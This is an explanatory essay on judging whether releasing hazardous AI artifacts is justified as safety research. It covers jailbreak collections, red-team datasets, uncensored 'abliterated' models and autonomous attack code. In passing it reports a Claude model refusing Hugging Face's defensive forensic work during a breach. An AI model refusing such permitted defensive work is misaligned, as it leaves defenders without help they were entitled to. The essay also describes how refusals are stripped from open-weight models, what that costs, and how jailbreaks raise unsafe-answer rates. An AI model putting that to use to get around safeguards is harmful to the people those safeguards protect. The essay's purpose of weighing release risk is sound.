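# Judging a Safety-Research Justification for Releasing Hazardous AI Artifacts

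## What is released, and what the research claim asserts

A hazardous artifact is a model, dataset, prompt collection or program that someone can use directly to cause harm. A paper that only describes one doesn't count, because the reader would still have to build it. AI safety researchers routinely make hazardous artifacts because they test safeguards by attacking them. Many publish these artifacts on hubs, which are sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub that host models, datasets and code for others to download. The research claim is the statement that publishing an artifact serves safety research. Some people who do no research publish the same kinds of files and make the same claim. Authors, hub moderators and peer reviewers have to decide whether it holds.

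### Four kinds of artifact

Most of the disputes concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help in making explosives. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an answer anyway, and a jailbreak collection is a published set of them. One collection might contain two hundred forbidden requests, each reworded as a poem, a disguise mentioned in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026). A developer's safety team would want the collection to test whether its next model still answers the reworded requests, and someone whose plain request for an explosives recipe was refused would want it to get the recipe.

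A red team attacks a system with the owner's consent, to find weak points before anyone else does. A red-team dataset is a collection of harmful requests, attack attempts or model answers used to test or train safeguards. For example, one might contain ten thousand requests for help with fraud, each with the model's reply and a label, "refused" or "complied". Engineers can train a filter on this data, but a fraudster can read the replies in which the model complied, and someone who wants a model without refusals can use the same data to build one.

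An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. One common kind is called "abliterated". An example would be a copy of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, that no longer refuses harmful requests about explosives. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that law enforcement may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. The same report mentions a pro-ISIS chat room participant who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building.

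Attack code is software that attacks an AI system or uses AI to attack other systems. Companies pay professionals called penetration testers to break into their networks, and a typical piece of attack code gives a language model a tester's tools and lets it work through a network alone. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that present such programs. In 72% of them, the stated justification is the shortage of human testers or the wish to spread security more widely, and a small hospital that cannot afford a tester would benefit. But anyone who obtains the program can also use it on a network without the owner's consent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) mentions an openly published program of this type that someone used to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

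### Dual use

All four kinds of artifact are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program that strips refusals from models, told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". That is true, but it does little to settle whether an artifact should be released, because kitchen knives and vials of smallpox are dual-use too. The decision depends on the balance between harm and benefit. Happe and colleagues argue that a maker ought to withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to malicious use significantly more than it aids defence. They concede that this contradicts the hacker tradition of full disclosure, whose adherents publish openly to force defenders to act.

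Withholding can also do harm. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face's staff first wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Opus for the forensic work. The model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, and the staff turned to an open-weight model, as Happe and colleagues recount. Their account does not describe that model as uncensored, so the episode does not directly support publishing uncensored models, but it does show that a refusal can hinder a defender during an emergency.

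What people build with an artifact often doesn't show whether they are using it for protective research or for harm. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, classified 1,643 GitHub applications that use or recommend uncensored models, and judged 25% explicitly malicious and 75% ambiguous. These two classes cover the whole sample, leaving no applications classed as plainly protective, so a judge cannot tell from the figures how much of the ambiguous 75% is research.

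Another reason models are harder to judge than pictures or posts is that a model is both content and a tool (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). A moderator can judge an image by looking at it, but the harm a model does depends on what people later ask it to do and what other software they connect it to.

### Why nobody can recall a file

A company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly close an account or tighten a filter, but a publisher can do neither once people have downloaded the model file. For example, Civitai, a site for image-generating models, announced that it would ban models depicting real people and gave uploaders a short period before removal. Its users organised an archive in that time and, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face.

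People copy uncensored language models even when there is no emergency. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of 3,471 originals on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, or about 2.4 copies each. The number varies widely, and one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies. Only 24% of the producers also redistribute, so other people do most of the copying. If a producer deletes an original, the copies can therefore remain under other people's accounts and in some cases on other sites.

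Attack code can become more capable after release without further work from its author, because users can replace the language model it uses with a newer one. The decision to release it is therefore in effect a one-time forecast of its risks for as long as it circulates. Happe and colleagues doubt that it is fair to blame authors for abilities nobody could have foreseen. General improvements in models are foreseeable, though, and only two of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit acknowledge that better models would increase the potential for abuse.

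### Four statements inside one claim

"I am publishing this for safety research" sounds like one assertion about motive. Taken as a justification, it contains four, and a judge can check each separately:

1. There is a definite research question.
2. Answering it needs the artifact and not only a description.
3. This form of release reaches the people who would do the work.
4. The gain exceeds the added risk, meaning the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it.

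A student might upload an uncensored model with the note "for safety research". A definite research question would be whether a filter still catches harmful answers when the model behind it never refuses, whereas "raising awareness" is too vague to be one. Testing the filter requires an uncensored model, because a description of one produces no answers for the filter to catch. But if only five laboratories in the world work on such filters, the student could email them instead of letting anyone download the model. Judging whether the gain from open release is worth the added risk requires estimates of both, and the student's note contains neither.

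The remedy depends on which statement fails. If there is no research question, there is no research benefit to weigh. If a description of the artifact would be enough, the student should publish the paper and keep the file private. If the release is wider than the work requires, the student should use gated access, which means releasing the artifact only to people who meet a condition. That condition can range from ticking a box to having their identity and project checked. Withholding the artifact from everyone is right only when the research gain would not justify the risk under any form of release.

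In practice, authors argue the easy part, which is that somebody would benefit. All 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit name a beneficiary, 44% also mention harms, and only four explicitly weigh harms against benefits and state a decision. Most of the papers were written before conferences introduced rules asking for such weighing, so it may be missing because nobody had yet asked for it. Readers still lack the statement on which the others depend.

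Some arguments for release are not research claims. Weidmann also told NPR that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". This is a political argument for open access. A judge may find it persuasive, but it supports none of the four statements and should be argued separately.

### Sincerity and sufficiency

A research claim can fail in two unrelated ways. It is insincere, or a pretext, if it does not state the real reason for the release. It is insufficient if any of the four statements is false, whatever the releaser believes.

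Suppose a doctoral student who has spent a year building fraud filters releases her whole red-team dataset, including three thousand replies in which a model explains workable scams. Her research claim is honest, but other filter builders needed only the requests and labels, so she should have withheld the replies. Now suppose a video maker releases a model that produces offensive text to attract viewers, and calls it research. The claim is a pretext, but a group that builds hate-speech detectors may still find the model useful for testing them. Gorwa and Veale allow for such research even with GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber trained on an extremist forum and used in what he called a prank.

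Sufficiency should decide the case, and sincerity should determine how far a judge relies on the releaser's word in deciding it. A judge who asked only about sincerity would approve the scam instructions and learn nothing about the second model's value. Sincerity still matters because much of the evidence about sufficiency comes from the releaser, including who requested the file, what the unread part of it contains, and whether anybody will really vet the applicants. Such assurances are worth little if the releaser has misstated the purpose.

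Sincere but insufficient safety justifications are probably common. In 91% of the papers Happe and Cito audited, the researchers describe how they kept the attack program from doing damage during their own experiments, by isolating it or keeping a person in control. People who take such precautions are unlikely to be posing as researchers. Only 15% of the papers report a concrete measure against misuse by others. Happe and Cito scored what the papers report, and some researchers may have held their code back for safety without saying so, but even their most generous reading raises the share only to 70%.

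### Who judges, and with what powers

The author is the first to judge whether to release an artifact, and only the author knows the real purpose, the full contents and the alternatives. Before publication, the author can withhold the artifact, cut it down or restrict who gets it, but afterwards can do almost none of this. The author also has a stake in the decision. USENIX, which runs one of the main computer security conferences, warns authors in its 2026 guidelines against making a decision first and then finding an ethical argument for it. Authors should ask how someone outside the project would judge the decision, and give separate reasons for doing the research and for publishing it.

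A hub's moderators see the file, the uploader's description and any user reports. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, a user who reports a repository picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working, or other) and adds a description, which opens a public discussion. Moderators cannot see the uploader's laboratory, if there is one, through any of this. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists the measures its staff consider for a model that users flag as high risk. They can make the model less visible, ask the uploader to gate it or make it private, or disable access, but these measures apply only on Hugging Face's own site.

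The wording of an upload can strongly affect whether a hub removes it. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and in October 2026 the company removed a model whose title advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found another abliterated version from the same uploader still available. Its title lacked those words, and users had to accept conditions to access it. The company did not explain why it treated the two models differently.

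Reviewers see a paper, and often the artifact itself, in confidence. Under USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), the rules for its 2027 security conference, they can reject a paper on ethical grounds or ask for more information about its ethics. An ethics section was compulsory the year before but is now only strongly encouraged. To be accepted, authors must make public every artifact they can, though "adversarial risk" is a valid reason for not sharing one. Reviewers cannot prevent release, because the rules let authors post a preprint during review and a rejected author can still upload the code.

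Security reviewers share a common starting point. Dittrich and Kenneally (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, adapted the 1979 Belmont Report, the American code for research on human subjects, to research on computers and networks. Four of the six security conferences whose rules Happe and Cito compared refer to it directly or indirectly. It sets out four principles:

- **Respect for persons:** researchers should obtain informed consent from their subjects, and should also consider people whom the work affects without studying them.
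- **Beneficence:** they should do no harm, assess risks and benefits systematically, and make the benefits as large and the harms as small as they can.
- **Justice:** they should distribute the benefits and burdens of research fairly.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** they should check what the law requires, be open about methods and results, and answer for what they do.

Beneficence bears most directly on the research claim. Dittrich and Kenneally ask researchers to consider how malicious actors might use published results and whether that harm could outweigh the benefits. They also make researchers responsible for bringing plausible risks to light, rather than leaving this to reviewers. Under justice, they add that attackers may exploit a published weakness faster than defenders can repair it, so a release that helps everyone in the long run can help attackers first.

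A judge applying the four statements to a real release starts with the added risk, because the less a file adds to what anyone can already download, the less justification it needs. The judge next examines how people have used comparable artifacts in research and in crime, then asks whether the claim is a pretext and looks for the least hazardous release that would still serve the purpose. Finally, the judge compares the case with earlier rulings, first by hubs and then by conferences and journals, and combines the answers into a decision.

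## Measuring what the release adds to what is already available

The added risk of a release is the difference in risk between uploading the file and withholding it. If the author withholds it, some of the people who would have downloaded it build their own version, some settle for a slightly worse file that is already online, and some give up. A fairly mild file that is the only one of its kind can therefore add more risk than a very dangerous one when the hub already hosts fifty like it.

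Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues brought this comparison into the debate about open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), under the name "marginal risk". In their six-step framework, the analyst names the threat, estimates how large the risk already is without open models, lists the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models make things worse, considers how easily people could defend against the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that this research was not enough to establish the marginal risk. They wrote about whole models, but the same comparison works for a single dataset or program.

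### A simple estimate

A judge can get a rough figure by multiplying three quantities:

*added risk = people newly able to do harm × share of them who would × harm each of them does*

The risk a release adds depends on how many downloaders could have made the model themselves. Suppose 10,000 people download an uncensored model, and 1% of those who gain an ability to do harm go on to use it. If 95% of the downloaders could have made the model themselves, the other 500 gain the ability and 5 of them misuse it. If only 20% could have made it, 8,000 gain the ability and 80 misuse it. If each misuser causes an average of $20,000 in fraud losses, the release adds $100,000 in expected losses in the first case and $1.6 million in the second.

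When nearly everyone who would misuse the artifact could have made it themselves, a small error in estimating that share greatly changes how many misusers the release adds. If the share is 90% rather than 95%, the release adds 10 misusers out of every 100 instead of 5, which is twice as many. "Most people could do this already" is therefore too vague to settle a case. A judge who can't determine the share precisely should try a high and a low estimate and see whether the decision changes.

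The estimate is also too low if it counts only people who could not have made the model themselves, because a ready-made copy may tempt others who could have made it but would never have bothered. Download counts overstate the number of users, because one person or automated system can fetch the same file many times. An average can also hide a rare disaster. If one misuser in a thousand did $1 billion of damage, the five misusers in the first case would add an expected loss of $5 million, fifty times the fraud losses.

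### "It is already public"

People usually defend a release by saying that the material is already public. Often some related material is public, and the judge has to find out exactly what it is. For an uncensored model, it might be an idea in a paper, a tool that automates the idea, or a finished model, and each leaves the user with a very different amount of work.

| What is already public | Skill the user still needs | Work the user still has to do | Money the user still has to spend |
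|---|---|---|---|
| An idea in a paper | Enough to turn the paper into a working program | Writing, testing and running the program | Computing time to alter the model, then to run it |
| A tool that automates the idea | Enough to install and start the tool | Waiting for the tool to finish | The same, minus some failed attempts |
| A finished download | Enough to run an open-weight model | Downloading the file | Computing time to run the model |

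How much money a finished download saves depends on the model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released in August 2026. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about $1,200, so experience would have saved about $3,200 on this model. A good tool can give a beginner part of that saving. A finished download saves the full cost of the alteration, though the user still has to rent data-centre hardware to run a model of this size. A small model that runs on a laptop is also cheap to alter, so the download mainly spares the user from needing the skill to alter it.

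A released model should be compared with the most convenient equivalent that people can already get. Even if the method has been public for years, a finished model can still add something because it is easier to use than a published method. Stokel-Walker reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called hosted models with their safeguards removed "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward acknowledged that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but said that distributing such models without restriction on a mass scale is very different.

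Woodward's argument is weaker if the people who can't strip a model's safeguards themselves would also do little damage with a stripped model. That is plausible when the crime itself takes skill, as breaking into a network used to, but it becomes less plausible as models take over the skilled part of the work. The argument's strength also depends on who is likely to misuse the model. A state intelligence service gains almost nothing from someone else's upload, while a teenager who wants to harass a classmate may depend on it.

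For the other kinds of artifact, what is new is often the way existing material has been put together. Every prompt in a collection of two hundred jailbreaks may already be on some forum, but if whoever compiled it has tested them all and ranked them by how often they work, the ranking is new and saves an attacker the testing. In a red-team dataset, the harmful requests are usually easy to write, but the model's replies may not be available anywhere else. An attack program may consist entirely of standard tools that nobody had connected before. A judge can ask the releaser to name the closest existing artifact, check that people can still download it, and list what the new one has that the old one lacks.

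If an equivalent is so easy to get that the release adds nothing for misusers, it adds nothing for researchers either. A releaser who uses this defence therefore needs some benefit specific to the new file to justify the release as research. For example, other groups may need the exact version to reproduce a published result. The file may also include expert labels, which help someone training a filter far more than someone looking for a scam script.

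Critics of the marginal-risk approach object that small additions accumulate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten releases each make a harmful task possible for another 5% of the people who want to attempt it. Each releaser can truthfully say that little has changed since the previous release, but after the tenth, half of those people can do a task that none of them could do at the start. A judge can guard against this by also comparing each release with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

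It also helps to compare the release with copies outside the judge's control. If fifty accounts on a hub offer the same file, the other forty-nine copies matter to an author who controls only one. The hub's moderators can decide about all fifty together, so the copies on other accounts are a weak argument for them, although copies on other sites still count.

### A test case: the refusal paper of 2024

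Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one feature of a model's internal activity largely determines whether it refuses. This held in all 13 open chat models they tested, and they published their code with the paper. Abliteration grew out of this work, so the paper is a useful case for comparing a forecast of added risk with what happened afterward.

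In their ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that anyone working on jailbreaks must consider whether the work enables new harms. They noted that people could already remove refusals from open-weight models by training them further. Their method was simpler because it required neither further training nor a set of harmful answers, and it cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. They concluded that it "marginally lowers the bar" but "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models". They added that misuse could become a significant risk in the near future as models improved.

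This statement is better than most. It names the existing alternative, states what the new method saves, and notes that the answer may change. But it describes the position of people who could already retrain a model, for whom the saving was indeed marginal. It does not estimate how many others would gain the ability once someone built an easy tool on the method or uploaded finished models. The method is a good candidate for automation because it has so few requirements.

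Uncensored models have since become common. Stokel-Walker reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face were tagged as uncensored in July 2026. The paper didn't necessarily cause this growth. People were already making uncensored models through further training before June 2024, and the number of capable open-weight models has since grown, giving people more models to uncensor and more reason to do so. Other groups were also close to the same finding. Arditi and colleagues cite several that had altered refusal or related behaviour by intervening on models' internals in 2023 and 2024, so someone else might well have published it within a year or so. In that case, the paper's added risk would be the extra misuse during that year, since later misuse would have happened anyway.

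The word "abliterated" is some evidence on the other side, because it comes from "ablation", the technical term for the operation in the paper. Makers who use the word are probably following the paper's approach or a descendant of it. But even an exact count of abliterated models would only show how popular the method is. Without the method, some of their makers would have used older training methods and others would have given up, and nobody knows how many would have done each.

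Researchers have also built on the finding and corrected it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes distinct internal patterns for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or refusing because a request is unclear. Such work counts as a benefit, but it depended far more on the paper than on the thousands of uploaded models.

Arditi is now less certain. Asked in November 2026 whether hubs should host abliterated models, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." That is compatible with the 2024 statement, because publishing a finding and hosting thousands of finished models are separate releases, each with its own added risk. The cost figures also suggest that hosting finished models adds risk. An uploader in 2024 could say that a finished 70-billion-parameter model saved its users $5 of computing, but for GLM-5.3 the saving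 is between $1,200 and $4,400.

### The MLCommons factors

Few releasers can put numbers on the three quantities in the estimate. A judge can still compare cases by looking at the weakness that the artifact exploits. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, list properties that should govern what a benchmark's makers publish. MLCommons is an industry and academic consortium that runs tests of AI systems, and this one, from October 2026, measures how well models withstand jailbreaks. Besides the possible downstream consequences, the list has four factors:

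- **Severity:** how bad the harm is if someone exploits the weakness.
- **Transferability:** whether an attack on one model also works on others.
- **Scalability:** whether one person can repeat the attack many times with little extra effort.
- **Patchability:** whether the developer can fix the weakness after publication.

A prompt that makes a single company's chatbot write insulting verses scores low on severity and transferability and high on patchability, because it does little harm, works on one system, and the company can fix it in a week. A program that generates working jailbreaks for most open-weight models, on any subject including explosives, is far more worrying because it scores high on severity, transferability and scalability, and low on patchability. Severity and scalability affect how much harm each misuser does, and transferability affects how many people would find the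 attack useful. Patchability determines how long the harm lasts, which the simple estimate leaves out. Attacks on open-weight models are especially hard to patch because a developer can't repair copies on other people's machines.

Maple and colleagues then ask whether a release only documents a weakness or also makes it substantially easier to exploit by saving an attacker work, skill or money. In their own tests of eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain harmful requests to 18.65% when the testers applied known jailbreaks. The published percentages document a weakness, but MLCommons withheld the prompts, which would have saved an attacker effort.

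The percentages also give a rough idea of what a collection of known jailbreaks adds. Someone who sends a hundred harmful requests to these models would get about 11 unsafe answers without the collection and about 19 with it. The increase was much larger, about 21 percentage points, for the three smaller models, which have up to 31 billion parameters. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without them. These figures are tentative because the sample is small and the automated graders made more errors than MLCommons aimed for.

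For an open-weight model, even the larger increase may add little in practice, because an attacker can often download a copy that hardly ever refuses. A jailbreak collection matters more for a closed model, one that runs only on its developer's servers, because no such copy exists and prompts may be the only way to get around its refusals. But the developer can patch the model, so much of the added risk falls before the fix, which makes the timing of publication unusually important.

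In deciding what to publish, Maple and colleagues judged each type of content by its worst realistic harm. Unlike the simple estimate, which averages over all misusers, this approach accounts for rare disasters that an average can hide. They also considered whether attackers lack information or material resources. They scrutinised indiscriminate weapons closely because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and specialised knowledge is the main obstacle, so a file that supplies that knowledge could add a lot. The same amount of information adds less when attackers already know what to do but lack money or materials.

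Judging only by the worst case would count against almost any capable model, since almost all have some terrible conceivable use. The worst case considered therefore has to be realistic. A reasonable compromise is to use the worst case for the few subjects where a single misuser could kill many people, and the average case for fraud, harassment and similar harms.

### Why a judgement expires

The same method for making an uncensored model can produce a much more dangerous result years later, because the underlying models improve. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 show how quickly this can happen. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected defenders because it could build cyberattacks.

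One test gave each model known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and required it to write a complete exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack the machine. According to Vonk's summary of the results, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 completed 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored zero.

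The attacks took little human work. In one session Vonk describes, a researcher spent less than an hour over the course of a day directing GLM-5.3, which found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. Professionals directed the models, so a beginner might well do worse.

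GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals, the share of clearly harmful requests it declined fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. It did as well as before on science questions, so the user lost almost no quality.

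Anthropic sells a competing closed model, and Vonk notes that its warning is commercially convenient. Wright (2026) argues in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that fears about open-weight models have at least as much to do with winning the AI race as with safety. But CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found a similar trend. In July, it rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. In September, it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI's scores show a wider gap than Anthropic's. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1%, while the best American result was 100%. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt.

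Suppose a moderator had allowed stripped copies of GLM-5.2 in June because the model could not build complete exploits. By the end of August, the same uploader could have posted a stripped GLM-5.3 with the same description and research claim, but the moderator's reason would no longer have applied. In the estimate, the number of people and the share who misuse the file might not have changed, but the harm each misuser could do would have risen sharply. A judge should therefore record which model a decision concerns and what that model could do, and reopen the question when a stronger one appears.

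A judgement can also become outdated because the added risk has fallen. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Modified versions appeared online within days of the release. The first good one added much more to what was already available than the tenth did.

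A broader version of the "already public" defence is that everyone will have the capability soon anyway. A column on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to improve their cybersecurity instead. That may be right in the long run, but a release that makes a capability public several months early still takes some time away from defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, as Import AI (2026) reports. During Anthropic's five-month head start, the defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

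Measurements of capability do not show how much harm has followed. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is a fair reason to lower estimates of the share of people who would misuse such a model, but only slightly. A month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model on private hardware leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model wrote an exploit.

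## Finding evidence of research use and of misuse

Research use of an artifact is easier to find than criminal use, because researchers usually publish their work and name the files they used, while criminals have reason to hide both. If an artifact has been online for three years and nobody can point to a project that needed it, that is strong evidence against the research claim. A lack of recorded crimes over the same period is much weaker evidence that nobody has misused it. If an artifact has not been released yet, anyone judging the claim has to look at the record of the most similar artifact that is already public.

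### What each kind of evidence proves

Some evidence shows that research depended on an artifact, while other evidence shows only that it is popular. The table lists the strongest evidence first.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A later paper that needed the artifact | Research depended on the file | Whether its authors could have got the file privately |
| A defence that engineers built or tested with it | Somebody put the file to protective use | Whether other material would have done as well |
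| A fix by the vendor | The weakness was real and worth reporting | Whether anyone except the vendor needed the file |
| Access requests with stated projects | Named people want the file for research | Whether the projects are genuine and anyone finishes them |
| Downloads and likes | People or machines fetched the file, or clicked a button | Who they are and what they did next |

A later paper that used the artifact is the strongest evidence of research use, because readers can check whether the work needed it. The paper should come from people with no connection to the releaser, because the releaser has an interest in making the artifact look useful.

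Even strong evidence may support only a narrower release than the author wants. If engineers improved a scam filter with only the requests and labels from a red-team dataset, their result doesn't justify publishing the model's replies too. A vendor who fixed a weakness after publication could often have fixed it after a private email.

Records of access requests exist only if the releaser required people to apply. A releaser who asked every applicant for a project description can show those records to someone judging the justification, but one who allowed anonymous downloads has only a download count.

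Evidence of misuse also varies in strength. The strongest is an investigation that ties a particular file to a particular crime, followed by a criminal service that runs on the file, and then a recommendation on a forum. NPR describes a recommendation that the AI security company Alice found on a cybercrime forum. One user wanted to get around a model's refusals in order to make scam calls, and another suggested Weidmann's program for removing refusals. The exchange shows intent, but not whether anybody made the calls. Laboratory tests in which a model answers harmful requests measure what a file can do rather than what people have done with it.

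### Why downloads cannot identify researchers

Releasers like to cite downloads because the numbers are large and easy to find. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models on Hugging Face and explained why this is not a count of users. Hugging Face publishes total downloads for each repository (the folder that holds a model's files), but not for each user. Someone who runs a model on a new rented computer every day downloads it again each time. Ten thousand downloads could come from ten thousand casual users, or from one laboratory whose testing system downloads the model onto 50 machines a night for 200 nights.

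The count can also be too low. A company that downloads a model once can offer it to thousands of customers over the internet, none of whom appear in the count. Sokhansanj thinks this is rare for uncensored models, having found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many developers.

Likes are also poor evidence of how people use a model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 11,598 models they classed as uncensored and found an average of 15,461 downloads but only 7 likes per model. The few people who like a model show that they approve of it, but not what they use it for.

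The type of file people choose doesn't reliably show whether they are hobbyists or researchers. More than half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's sample contain files in a format designed for ordinary computers, and the most common model size, about 8 billion parameters, fits on a good gaming graphics card. That would suit a hobbyist or a doctoral student with no budget. In one of the few published experiments that needed models without refusals, the researchers ran them on a laptop with no separate graphics card.

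### How many uncensored models there are

Sokhansanj found models by searching Hugging Face for keywords in their names, tags and descriptions. The keywords included "uncensored" and "jailbreak", but also "roleplay", which many makers of harmless storytelling models use. After Sokhansanj removed image generators and other unrelated software, 8,608 repositories remained as of 9 September 2025, less than half a percent of the models on the site. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular, unmodified Alibaba model.

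The repositories belong to 1,303 accounts, but the top 20 received 85.8% of the downloads and the top five 60.6%. One account hosts 1,593 repositories. Sokhansanj infers from the account names that most uploaders are individuals or small teams, not institutions. Several of the largest accounts mainly convert other people's models into convenient formats. Such an uploader may know nothing about how people use the models, so a research claim on the account's page deserves little weight unless the original maker can support it.

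To check whether the models behave as labeled, Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. The altered models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the ordinary models with 19.2%. An AI grader scored the answers, and on a sample of 300 it almost always agreed with Sokhansanj about whether a model had complied.

"Unsafe" was a broad category in this test. Sokhansanj based some requests on Chinese law, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. But on requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models, so the 20 tested were not a random sample. The test still shows that these labels are often accurate, so a moderator shouldn't assume that "uncensored" is just advertising.

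Counts from 2026 vary widely, partly because people count different things. NPR reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In an April report, Alice (2026) counted over 4,800 models with that tag. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used the refusal-stripping program to make more than 3,500 models (reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026).

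| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models that a classifier judged to lack safeguards | 11,598 | About 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match a keyword | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| Alice | April 2026 | Models with the tag "abliterated" | Over 4,800 | Over 3.5 million |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 | Not given |
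| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Weidmann's program | Over 3,500 | 13 million |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 | Not given |

The total for Lin and colleagues is their average multiplied by the number of models. Alice's and Weidmann's figures are hard to reconcile, since Weidmann claims almost four times as many downloads for fewer models a month later. One possible reason is that Hugging Face publishes two download figures for each repository, one for the past month and one for all time, and the two are easy to mix up. A judge who receives a download figure should ask which of the two it is.

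The tenfold rise since 2024 is in abliterated models only. These now outnumber models uncensored in other ways, according to research that NPR cites, so some makers have probably switched methods. Sokhansanj's larger count from 2025 covers all methods, and the total has probably grown much less than tenfold since 2024. Many of the models are also duplicates. About three quarters of those that Lin and colleagues identified are compressed copies of other models.

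### What "Consiglieres in the Shadow" found about crime

To study how criminals use uncensored models, Lin and colleagues first had to find the models. Many uploaders describe their models poorly, so a keyword search misses some. They collected 17,104 candidates and drew a graph linking each one to the models and datasets used to make it. A model is probably uncensored, whatever its description says, if someone made it by training an already uncensored model on a dataset full of abuse.

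They then trained a classifier on 1,218 models labeled "uncensored" and 1,218 whose developers described safety training. It classified 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored. When the researchers tested 84 of these with harmful requests, the models answered 69% of the requests. A comparison group of 22 models with safeguards answered 23%.

The classifier looks for missing safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them, so its results include ordinary models released with little or no safety training. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are standard releases from the French company Mistral or the research group EleutherAI. They account for about 73 million of the 179 million total downloads, or 40%. The total therefore greatly overstates demand for uncensored models, if that means models someone has altered.

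The researchers next looked for applications that run on these models. They started with 853 websites that advertised uncensored AI services and confirmed that 52 used at least one model from their list. Of these, 37 offered "not safe for work" role-play, such as erotic chat, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code; some offered both. One erotic chat service had more than 14,000 active users and ran on two uncensored models that it had renamed. Journalists had reported that the service contained prompts involving child sexual abuse, and the service later began to remove them. This is fairly strong evidence of misuse because it connects identifiable models to a named service with customers.

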